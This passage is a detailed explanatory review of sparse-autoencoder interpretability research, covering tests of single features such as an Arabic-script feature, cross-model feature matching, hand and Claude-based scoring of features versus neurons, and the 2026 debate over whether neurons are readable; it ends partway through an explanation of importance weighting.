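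Most of the Arabic feature's logit weights are close to zero. A small, separate group of weights is much higher, and these appear to belong to Arabic characters and to tokens that help form them, such as the bytes that begin many Arabic characters.

A large logit weight doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect. A feature with an activation of 6 and a logit weight of 0.5 on some token adds 3 to that token's logit, which multiplies the token's odds by about 20. If the odds were one in a million, they rise to only one in 50,000. The weights might also be too small to matter, or the approximation of layer normalisation might be poor.

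The second check, ablation, addresses these doubts by removing the feature from real runs of the model. The researchers ran a passage through the model up to the MLP layer and computed the feature's activation *f*<sub>i</sub> at each token. They then replaced the neuron activations *x* with *x* − *f*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub>, ran the rest of the model and recorded how the probability of each actual next token changed. They subtracted from the original activations rather than the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction error did not affect the comparison. Without the feature, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well. Only its predictions of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts improved. Both effects were larger where the feature had been more active.

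For the third check, the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held A/1/3450 at its highest observed activation while the model continued the text. The continuation matched the interpretation of the feature. In a one-layer model, this test adds little evidence beyond the logit weights, since holding a feature at a high value favours the tokens with the largest weights. Ablation is the more demanding test because it measures the feature's contribution at its natural strength in real text.

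### The Arabic feature: whether it is a neuron

Some models have fairly monosemantic neurons, so the dictionary might have just rediscovered one. To check, the researchers looked for neurons whose 20 most strongly activating texts included Arabic script. They found one neuron, with one text in Arabic and 18 in English.

The feature's direction also involves many neurons. Of its 512 weights, 27 have a magnitude of at least 0.1, compared with about 0.04 for every weight if a direction of length 1 were spread evenly. The three weights with the largest magnitudes are negative, so the feature lowers the reconstructed activations of those neurons when it is active.

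A feature with many weights could still be essentially one neuron, if the other weights only cancelled that neuron's responses to irrelevant text. To check this for the Arabic feature, the researchers searched for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's. They found neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Its top logit weights include Russian and Korean tokens. Languages are good candidates for sharing neurons because a passage is rarely in two of them at once, so they seldom interfere. Someone who studied only the model's neurons would have seen almost no sign of an Arabic feature.

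That conclusion depends on the size of the model. In a much larger one, Arora and colleagues found several single neurons that separated Arabic perfectly from the alternatives in a language task (an AUROC of 1.000, where guessing scores 0.5), but they found no single neuron that controlled the output language. A layer with only 512 neurons can't easily devote one to 0.13% of the text, and the 2023 result doesn't show that larger models face the same constraint.

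To test the last claim, the researchers compared A/1/3450 with every feature in B/1, the matching dictionary for model B, over about 41 million tokens. The best match, B/1/1334, had an activation correlation of 0.91. It is also active on Arabic script, makes the same kinds of token more likely, and is more specific to the script than A/1/3450 at low activations.

### DNA, Hebrew and base64

The researchers ran much the same tests on the other three features. The correlations with the stand-ins vary widely, but the matches in model B are all close.

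| Context | Feature | Correlation with stand-in | Most correlated neuron in model A | Best match in B/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | 489: various non-English languages | B/1/1334 (0.91) |
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | 67: almost entirely other text | B/1/3680 (0.92) |
| Hebrew | A/1/416 | 0.55 | 489, at a correlation of only 0.10 | B/1/1901 (0.92) |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | 470 (0.18): base64, code, HTML and web addresses | B/1/2165 (0.85) |

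A low correlation between a feature and its stand-in can mean that either one is imprecise. For DNA, the researchers examined random examples on which the two disagreed. In all but two, the feature did indicate a DNA sequence. A space between "TGG" and "AGT", for instance, makes the stand-in reject a sequence. The feature is also active on the punctuation that introduces the sequence in "5'-TCT". This notation is standard, and ablating the feature made the letters after the punctuation harder to predict. The feature can miss the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only feature active.

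The base64 stand-in, by contrast, is too broad. Hexadecimal strings score highly on it because they look very unlike ordinary text and their characters, the digits and the letters A to F, are all valid base64. But a separate feature, A/1/3817, predicts them. The other two base64 features in A/1 cover some of what A/1/2357 misses, including single digits. For Hebrew, feature A/1/1016 is active on the token that begins most Hebrew characters, which may partly explain why A/1/416 misses some Hebrew text.

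These explanations are plausible, and the DNA examples support the one for DNA well. But a sensitivity test is hard to fail if every case where the feature is inactive can be attributed to another feature. The evidence supports the claims that A/1/2357 is specific to base64 and affects the model's predictions, but not the claim that this one feature is active whenever base64 is present.

The logit weights for base64 are also harder to interpret than those for Arabic. A token is either in Arabic script or not, but "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. The base64 feature's weights therefore show no clear gap between base64 tokens and other tokens.

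Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the four features for ease of analysis. Each feature responds to a context defined by a fixed set of characters, so a short formula can recognise that context. Such a formula would be harder to write for text about fantasy games, for which they also found a feature. The four cases show that a dictionary can contain features like these, but not how common such features are.

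### Matching the whole dictionary

The comparison with model B doesn't require a stand-in, so the researchers could extend it to every feature in A/1. They paired each one with the feature in B/1 that had the highest activation correlation with it. The median correlation for these pairs was 0.72. The same search between the neurons of the two models gave a median of 0.46.

Features therefore recur more reliably than neurons, although the comparison somewhat favours features. A close match is easier to find in a larger pool, and a feature in A/1 has 4,096 candidates to match, while a neuron has only 512. The four chosen features have matches between 0.85 and 0.92, well above the median, so they are unusually reproducible as well as unusually easy to test.

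The search also allows several features in one dictionary to match the same feature in the other, so a median of 0.72 does not imply a one-to-one correspondence. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) found such many-to-one matches when they used the same kind of matching on other models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some matches may be weaker because the dictionaries divided the same material differently, or because the two models learned different underlying features.

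### Why logit weights agree less than activations

Two features that are active on the same tokens might still do different things. The researchers found much lower agreement between logit weights than between activations. The Arabic pair has an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of 0.23.

The most extreme pair is A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, whose activations correlate at 0.98 but whose logit weights correlate negatively. Both features are active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that follows.

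The correlation is low because it counts every token in the vocabulary equally. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and two features both give the full stop a weight of 5 and every other token unrelated random weights with a typical size of 0.5. The features have the same function, but their logit weights correlate at only about 0.002, and a slight chance correlation among the other 49,999 weights could make the overall correlation negative. In the real pair, the full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models.

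The researchers needed a measure that counts a logit weight only where it matters. Ablating every feature on every token would have provided one, but at great expense, so they computed an attribution score for feature *i* at each position *j* in the text:

*f*<sub>i</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>) × *v*<sub>i</sub>(*t*<sub>j+1</sub>)

A feature's attribution is its activation on the current token multiplied by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. For the *PLOS ONE* feature, the next token is usually a full stop, so the weights on other tokens hardly affect the score. The researchers collected these scores over a random sample of text and correlated them between models. Pairs of features with similar activations also had similar attributions, so features active in the same places were useful for predicting the same tokens. They concluded that activation correlation is a good enough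 measure of similarity in both activation and attribution in one-layer models.

The two measures are not independent, however. An attribution score is zero wherever the feature is inactive, so two features with matching activations already agree at most positions. The comparison is still informative, because opposite effects on the next token would have produced a negative correlation.

Bricken and colleagues suggested that interference explains why the model has tens of thousands of logit weights that seem to do nothing. On their account, the ideal value for most of these weights may be zero, but features that share neurons cannot all have independent effects. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the pattern in an artificial network that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. They identified the useful weights by removing each weight and measuring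 how the loss changed. The useful weights agreed between two networks with different random seeds, but the interference weights did not, much as in the Arabic pair. They describe the work as very preliminary. They needed a more complicated network to reproduce the overlap in the base64 weights, and the resemblance disappeared when the network was trained to convergence.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) provides stronger evidence by measuring the effect of individual connections in a trained one-layer transformer. In the direct path from input token to output, which involves no dictionary, the largest weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. That sequence never occurs in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on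 the output raised the loss by only about 0.01.

Turner and colleagues also examined features from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. One feature for Chinese text had clean logit weights, with the largest on Chinese punctuation and the opening bytes of Chinese characters. Another was active mainly on the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights were on Arabic-script tokens, and these connections were useless or harmful. Labelling this feature from its logit weights alone would have given the wrong answer. The 2023 interpretation of A/1/3450 avoids this problem because the activations and the ablations both support it, but the many features that nobody has examined in this way are at greater risk of being mislabelled.

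### What two matched models can show

Models A and B share their data, architecture and training settings. Bricken and colleagues call agreement between them "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

Such agreement makes it unlikely that the features are an accident of one training run, but it cannot show that they belong to the models more than to the text. Two networks that passed their input along almost unchanged would also give matching features, because both would reflect the same data. The agreement in attributions is stronger evidence that the features belong to the models, since the autoencoders never saw the models' outputs. As a direct control, the researchers also trained a dictionary on a copy of model A with shuffled weights. The comparison also cannot rule out a bias in the method, because the same kind of autoencoder might impose similar features on both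 models.

The 0.72 figure is also hard to interpret because both the language model and the dictionary changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries can differ considerably even for a single model, although those trained with an L1 penalty, like the 2023 dictionaries, were more stable than a newer type. Some of the shortfall from a perfect match may therefore come from the autoencoders. The poorly matched features may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that features that recur across dictionary runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

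Bricken and colleagues also compared their features with neurons described in the literature. Their earlier SoLU models had neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals text, and the new dictionaries have a feature for each. They also found features for Australia, Canada and Africa that resemble "region neurons" in models trained on both images and text, but no clear counterpart to those models' emotion neurons. These comparisons cover more varied models, but they are based only on similar descriptions, and a search through many thousands of features is likely to turn up some similarities.

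Lan and colleagues later compared models that differ more, using different sizes and versions within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They paired features by activation and found that the geometric relations among the paired features were much more similar across models than under random pairing. But they had first discarded pairs that were most active on punctuation or spaces, and pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, so their result describes a favourable subset of each dictionary.

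*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to four models of about a billion parameters from different families, each with its own tokenizer. Matching dictionaries after training them separately recovered only part of the correspondence. A single dictionary trained on all four models had features whose activation correlations between models were 1.8 times as high, and it kept 96.6% of the separate dictionaries' reconstruction quality. The correlation is higher partly because the training rewards features from one model for reconstructing the activations of the others. The training did not directly optimise the features' meanings, but their written descriptions still carried over from one model to another.

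## Scoring features and neurons by hand

The comparison with model B covered every feature in A/1, but a feature can appear in both models' dictionaries even if nobody can interpret it. To find out how interpretable a typical feature is, Bricken and colleagues had a person score a random sample of features, mixed with some of the model's neurons. They wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement.

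### One rater and 412 intervals

Adam Jermyn, an author of the study, did all the scoring by hand, without being told whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. He had drawn up the scoring rules with his co-author Nick Turner. Anyone can browse the published features, and colleagues at Anthropic helped to explore them at an event the researchers called a "Feature Party", but none of this browsing produced scores.

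He scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, about 4% of all units, excluding dead and ultralow density features. Each unit has 11 intervals, and he scored an average of two or three for each of the 162 units, which came to about 1% of all intervals.

Blinding gives some protection against an author's bias toward his own method, but it may not have been complete, because someone who has spent months with these visualisations may recognise a neuron by its jumble of examples. A second rater from outside the team would have shown how far the scores depended on Jermyn's own judgment.

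### Why the examples came from the whole range

In their earlier work, the researchers had mostly looked at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. They came to see this as a weakness, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their highest activations. For example, a hypothetical neuron might reach an activation of 10 on Korean text but only 4 on academic citations. Its twenty strongest examples would all be Korean, so a reader who saw only those would call it a Korean neuron.

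If weak activations are much more common than strong ones, a random sample of all the tokens that activate the neuron will contain few of the strong activations, which affect the output most. The researchers instead divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. For the invented neuron, citations would then appear among the examples from the lowest four or so intervals.

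Even sampling gives an interval that contains a hundred tokens the same weight as one that contains a hundred thousand. The scores therefore show whether one description holds at every activation strength, but not what share of a feature's activity it covers.

### The rubric

The rubric has six steps. In the first, which earns no points, the rater interprets the unit using its positive logit weights and its activations across all the intervals. The other five steps are ratings, which the table shows with scores for two intervals of the Arabic feature, A/1/3450. These scores are illustrative, not Jermyn's, and are based on the tests of that feature described earlier.

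| Step | Points | A/1/3450, strongest interval | A/1/3450, weakest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Form an interpretation | none | "Arabic script" | "Arabic script" |
| 2. Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. How well the highlighted, high-activation tokens fit it | 0–5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4. How well the positive logit effects fit it | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. If some logit effects don't fit, whether their size sets them apart from those that do | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
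| 6. How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | at most 14 | 14 | 10 |

The points in the table add up to 15, but the highest possible score is 14. Step 5 gives its point only when some of the logit effects don't fit the interpretation, and a unit with such effects can earn at most 2 on step 4, so the two steps together are worth at most 3. A feature with a few stray logit effects can still score 14 if they clearly differ in size from the ones that fit. Allowing this is sensible if features that share neurons interfere with one another.

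In the illustration, the two intervals' scores differ only because of the third step. Nearly all the tokens at the feature's strongest activations are Arabic, but only a quarter of those at its weakest are, and the weak interval still gets 10 points. If a rater keeps the other ratings fixed, a fully understood feature gets 9 points even for an interval in which no token fits the description. Jermyn may well have lowered his confidence when he rated such an interval, but the rubric didn't require it. A high total is therefore better evidence that someone can explain the feature as a whole than that the explanation fits the interval.

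"Specific" means something different here than in the tests of single features. It describes the interpretation, so "Arabic script" scores higher than "foreign text". None of the steps tests whether the feature is active every time its context occurs, so a feature that misses half of all Arabic text could get full marks.

### Twelve for features, zero for neurons

The median feature interval scored 12, which Bricken and colleagues take to mean that the rater had a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis that also made sense of the logit weights. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. "Very subjectively", they found features that scored above 8 quite interpretable.

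These medians mean that at least half of the scored feature intervals reached 12, well above the threshold of 8 for a readable interval, while at least half of the neurons stayed at the bottom of the scale. The sample cannot give an exact percentage for the whole dictionary. Even if all 162 units had been features, a random sample of that size would estimate a share near one half only to within about 8 percentage points. Intervals from the same feature also share most of their ratings, so 412 intervals carry less information than 412 separate features would. But a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale is far too wide to be explained by sampling error, and features were also easier to explain than neurons when a language model later scored the whole dictionary.

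A score of zero is less informative than a score of twelve. A rater who has no interpretation can't be confident in it or compare it with the tokens, so the other ratings are also zero. A neuron that responds to four clear but unrelated patterns and a neuron with no discernible pattern could therefore both score zero.

The interpretations also fitted a feature's stronger activation intervals better than its weaker ones. The researchers suggest that a feature may lie at a slight angle to the direction they wanted to find. Suppose the angle is 20 degrees, and the feature's activation is the part of the input that lies along its direction. An input of strength 10 along the desired direction gives an activation of 9.4. An unrelated input of the same strength, at right angles to the desired direction but on the side towards which the feature leans, gives 3.4. The unrelated inputs then appear only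 among the weak activations, in the lower third or so of the feature's range. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say they don't believe their features are completely monosemantic, and that some polysemanticity may be hidden at low activations.

Another limitation of a random sample is that it gives features that hardly matter to the model the same weight as important ones. Bricken and colleagues invite readers to check this by sorting the published features by measures of importance, such as maximum activation, or to sort them at random and repeat the scoring. They believed, based on the many features they had inspected, that the caveats to their experiments did not affect the results.

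### Cammarata's case for neurons

The neurons' score of zero remained influential because it gave researchers a reason to study learned features instead of the network's own units. Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, argued against that reason in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He had helped establish the view he now rejects when he and Chris Olah found the circuit in the image network Inception v1 that introduced many researchers to superposition. He also commented on the dictionary study before its publication.

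Cammarata cites the median of 0 out of 14, along with a 2023 project he had started at OpenAI that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, though many also have minor, closely related functions. Around 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

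The idea of a pole needs some explanation, because the neurons of the 2023 model have only one. A ReLU neuron computes a single weighted sum and is never negative. Qwen's neurons are gated. Each computes two weighted sums, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

SiLU(*g*) × *u*

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that brings strongly negative values close to zero, so the neuron contributes almost nothing when *g* is strongly negative. When *g* is positive, the activation can be positive or negative depending on *u*. Each sign is one pole. A neuron that activated positively on ships and negatively on tax forms would therefore count as two clean poles, although a rater judging the whole neuron would call it mixed. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and those two poles could still respond to different things.

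Cammarata explains most of what still looks polysemantic by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and then to related things as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Some of the other text it responds to looked unrelated until he noticed that the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it analysed only the preceding text.

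Cammarata also reinterprets the image-recognition evidence. The famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview with Cammarata in *MIT Technology Review*. He and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception v1. Architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the network's size or training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for several kinds.

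Cammarata describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis, and he acknowledges that the 90% figure is imprecise. It depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one thing. He writes that including weak activations mostly adds related jobs and seldom makes a readable neuron unreadable. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only their strong activations. He included an overall figure partly because early readers felt unanchored without one.

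### Tests of what neurons do

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 10 and studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

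They then traced how earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and how later parts use its output, and grouped these pathways into "modes", meaning distinct jobs. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming part of their causal effect. Finally, AI agents investigated neurons by experiment and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

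- A language model that had only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and put in its place the activations that a model had guessed from the description, in the neuron's strong range. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best.
- The descriptions were good enough for a model to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

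The detection test is the easiest of these to pass. Random text rarely resembles the text that activates a particular neuron, so a description that is much too broad can still do well. Guessing activations token by token is harder, and if the guessed activations repair the model's predictions, that is good evidence that the description captures what the neuron does when it matters. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, with more than one meaning.

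Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, whose researchers had given neurons the score of zero. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have only that answer in common, and an existing automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

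In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is different from the share of polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can respond to unrelated subjects on separate occasions. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to two quite different subjects but doesn't contribute both at once.

Neurons have also been of some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers picked neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as trained methods did. A neuron doesn't have to be perfectly monosemantic to be useful in this way, but it would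 be hard to choose one that nobody could form a hypothesis about.

### An argument about superposition

Linsefors (2026) followed on November 27 with a theoretical argument, *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, that typical transformers compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons of their MLP layers. She limits the claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. She also cites results from VPD, a method published by Goodfire for analysing a language model's parameters, which finds fewer active components in MLP layers than there are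 neurons.

If Linsefors is right, superposition doesn't explain why the neurons are unreadable, but they are still unreadable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways in which a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent two concepts along the perpendicular directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The concepts don't outnumber the neurons or interfere with each other, but each neuron helps represent both. The one-neuron calculation in the 2023 study leads to the same conclusion in a different way. A median score of 0 is therefore compatible with Linsefors's argument, but the argument conflicts with the researchers' explanation of the score and with their reason for expecting a dictionary to need more entries than the layer has neurons.

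### Objections to the new results

Press coverage of Cammarata's essay included several sceptics. According to the news summary of his interview, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda, who had replicated the 2023 study, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) presents Nanda as disputing that most neurons are readable, which goes further than that remark. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

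Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible, because a person could have an accurate label for every neuron and still not know how millions of them together produce an answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured part of this difficulty by applying the Goodfire sparsity test to 23 open models. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

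| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises. An explanation of one prediction in the largest Gemma model might therefore have to mention a quarter of a million neurons, however clear each one was. This is a reason to doubt that large models will be easy to understand, but it doesn't affect the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai promised a separate labelling study to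 test that estimate.

The same measurements make the Goodfire sparsity result look less striking. Tigges and colleagues had left alone one expert that is active on every token. For the other experts, 7.8% of active neurons were kept. When inneratom-ai included the always-active expert, the figure rose to about 18% under the original rule, or 12% if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, because neurons in an expert that receives only certain kinds of token can respond only to those kinds. When a simple clustering method sorted the same tokens in place of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The Qwen model may behave differently, because its routing depends much less on the token's identity.

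In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the writer testingthewaters welcomes the Goodfire work but notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in those situations. The 2023 scores have the same limit, since Jermyn judged features by examples from ordinary text.

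### Whether this changes the score of the 512 neurons

The 2023 and 2026 researchers measured different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria that researchers use for calling a unit monosemantic:

- It is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It has one causal role.
- Nobody can split it into smaller parts.

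Criteria for judging features and neurons differ, so one unit can pass some and fail others. Jermyn's rubric covers whether the inputs are coherent, the description is specific, and the logit effects make sense. Tigges and colleagues give priority to a unit's causal role and treat the similarity of its inputs as secondary. Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure concerns outputs.

The difference in criteria doesn't fully explain the zero. Jermyn could see the neurons' logit weights, so a neuron that always promoted "John" would have given him a clue. He also looked at weak activations, while the 2026 studies concentrated on strong ones, but that isn't a sufficient explanation either, because his intervals divided the range by size and not by percentile. If a neuron's activations followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the 97th percentile in a sample of a million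 tokens would be only about a quarter of the maximum. Roughly three quarters of Jermyn's intervals would then fall within the strong range that Tigges and colleagues consider readable. He should have been able to form at least some hypothesis about a neuron that was clear in that range.

Differences between the models could matter more. Model A has 512 neurons, while the smallest model in the Gemma family needs about 27 times that many for a single token. A gated neuron multiplies two sums, which may make it easier to confine to cases where two conditions both hold than a ReLU neuron, which has only one sum. In a deep network, later layers can also use the same neuron differently in different contexts, which is part of how Tigges and colleagues identify its functions. Model A has no later layers, so a neuron that is active on Korean and on citations favours the same next tokens in both.

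Evidence from older networks is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that also used ReLU, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata's retrained versions of Inception v1 suggest that a small network's neurons should be coarse rather than arbitrary. Two neurons in model A fit that suggestion: neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and neuron 470, whose inputs one could call text for machines. But a rater who saw "non-English text" would have had a hypothesis, though not a very specific one, and Jermyn had none for at least half of the neurons he scored.

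Cammarata credits the improvement since 2023 to better tools and to modern models, and studies of Qwen and Llama change both at once. Applying the 2026 methods to model A, whose 512 neurons are online beside the features of A/1, would separate the two effects. If agents could write descriptions that predicted those neurons' activations, Jermyn's median score of zero for neurons would have been a failure of the rating method. If they could not, the neurons of this small model would be as unreadable as he found them, and the clearer neurons in later studies would be due to other architectures or greater size. Either way, his comparison between features and neurons would keep some of its force, because he scored both in the same model, blind and by the same rules. None of the 2026 percentages for neurons comes from such a comparison.

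## Scoring every feature with a language model, and the random-weights control

Jermyn's hand scores covered about 1% of the activation intervals. To score all the live features of A/1 and the model's neurons, Bricken and colleagues used Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time. Claude described each feature from examples, then used only the description to predict where the feature would be active in new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. But the researchers also ran the procedure on a model whose weights they had shuffled, destroying everything it had learned, and that model's features got a higher median score than the trained model's.

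### The method Anthropic adapted

The scoring procedure came from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Nick Cammarata, who wrote the 2026 essay in defence of neurons, had the initial idea. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure in three steps. First, an explainer model takes text marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation. Next, a simulator model uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some other text. Finally, the score is calculated as the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

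The result depends heavily on which texts the two models are given. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and drew the explainer's examples from the 20 that activated the neuron most. Random text posed a problem for scoring because most neurons are rarely active on it, so they also scored explanations on a mixture of top texts and random ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which the explainer is given five strongly activating fragments, and the simulator is tested on five more and on five random fragments.

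Bricken and colleagues objected that, for a rarely active feature, such a mixture mostly tests whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero. They kept the explain-and-predict design but took examples from the whole range of activations, as in their hand scoring.

OpenAI's own results gave some reason for caution. In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the high-scoring explanations, testing whether each neuron was active on all and only the text its explanation described, and whether it mediated that concept in the model's computation. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal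 effect.

### From 49 examples to one number

Claude saw up to 49 examples when it wrote a description and up to 60 different ones when it made predictions.

| Kind of example | For writing the description | For testing it |
|---|---|---|
| From the strongest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| From the 12 other intervals, two each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
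| Total | 49 | 60 |

The researchers rounded activations to whole numbers from 0 to 9, a scale they adapted from Bills and colleagues. To get a description, they also gave Claude the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights, a label giving each example's interval, and eight demonstrations in which people reasoned their way to descriptions of other features. They told Claude to answer succinctly, without listing particular tokens.

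A new Claude session then received the description and the 60 test examples in random order, with blanks where the activations should go. Each example was nine tokens long, so Claude had to fill in 540 numbers. The researchers scored these with Spearman's correlation, which measures how well the rankings of the predicted and true values agree. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. When Claude predicted the same number everywhere, usually zero, there was no ranking to compare, so the researchers recorded a score of 0.

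The 20 examples of familiar tokens in unfamiliar contexts address a known weakness of scoring by simulated activations, which tends to score overly broad descriptions too highly. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for the same task, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every activation but is too broad. Anthropic's test penalizes such descriptions. If a feature is active on "the" only in text about machine learning, a description that mentions only the word "the" will fail on most of the 20 examples.

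Two problems with the procedure could have distorted the scores. Claude made its predictions for all 60 examples in one response, which saved computation but meant that earlier answers could influence later ones. Claude also sometimes failed to mark off its final description, so the second session received its whole chain of reasoning. That reasoning could include specific words from the examples. This happened for 13% of features and 19% of neurons, so any advantage would have gone more often to neurons. Long and short descriptions also scored about the same.

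### Why weighting by rarity pushes scores toward zero

Half of the test examples came from a feature's activation intervals, but most features are active on only one token in a thousand to one in a million. The researchers tried to correct for this with importance weighting. Each token from random text gets a weight of 1. An example from an activation interval gets a much smaller weight, equal to the feature's density multiplied by the share of its nonzero activations that fall in that interval.

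As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and each of the 30 examples from its intervals contains one active token. Claude identifies all 30 but also wrongly marks one of the 90 tokens of random text as active. If activations are either on or off, the unweighted correlation is 0.98. With importance weights, the 30 active tokens together weigh about 0.0002 and the wrongly marked token weighs 1, so the correlation falls to about 0.014.

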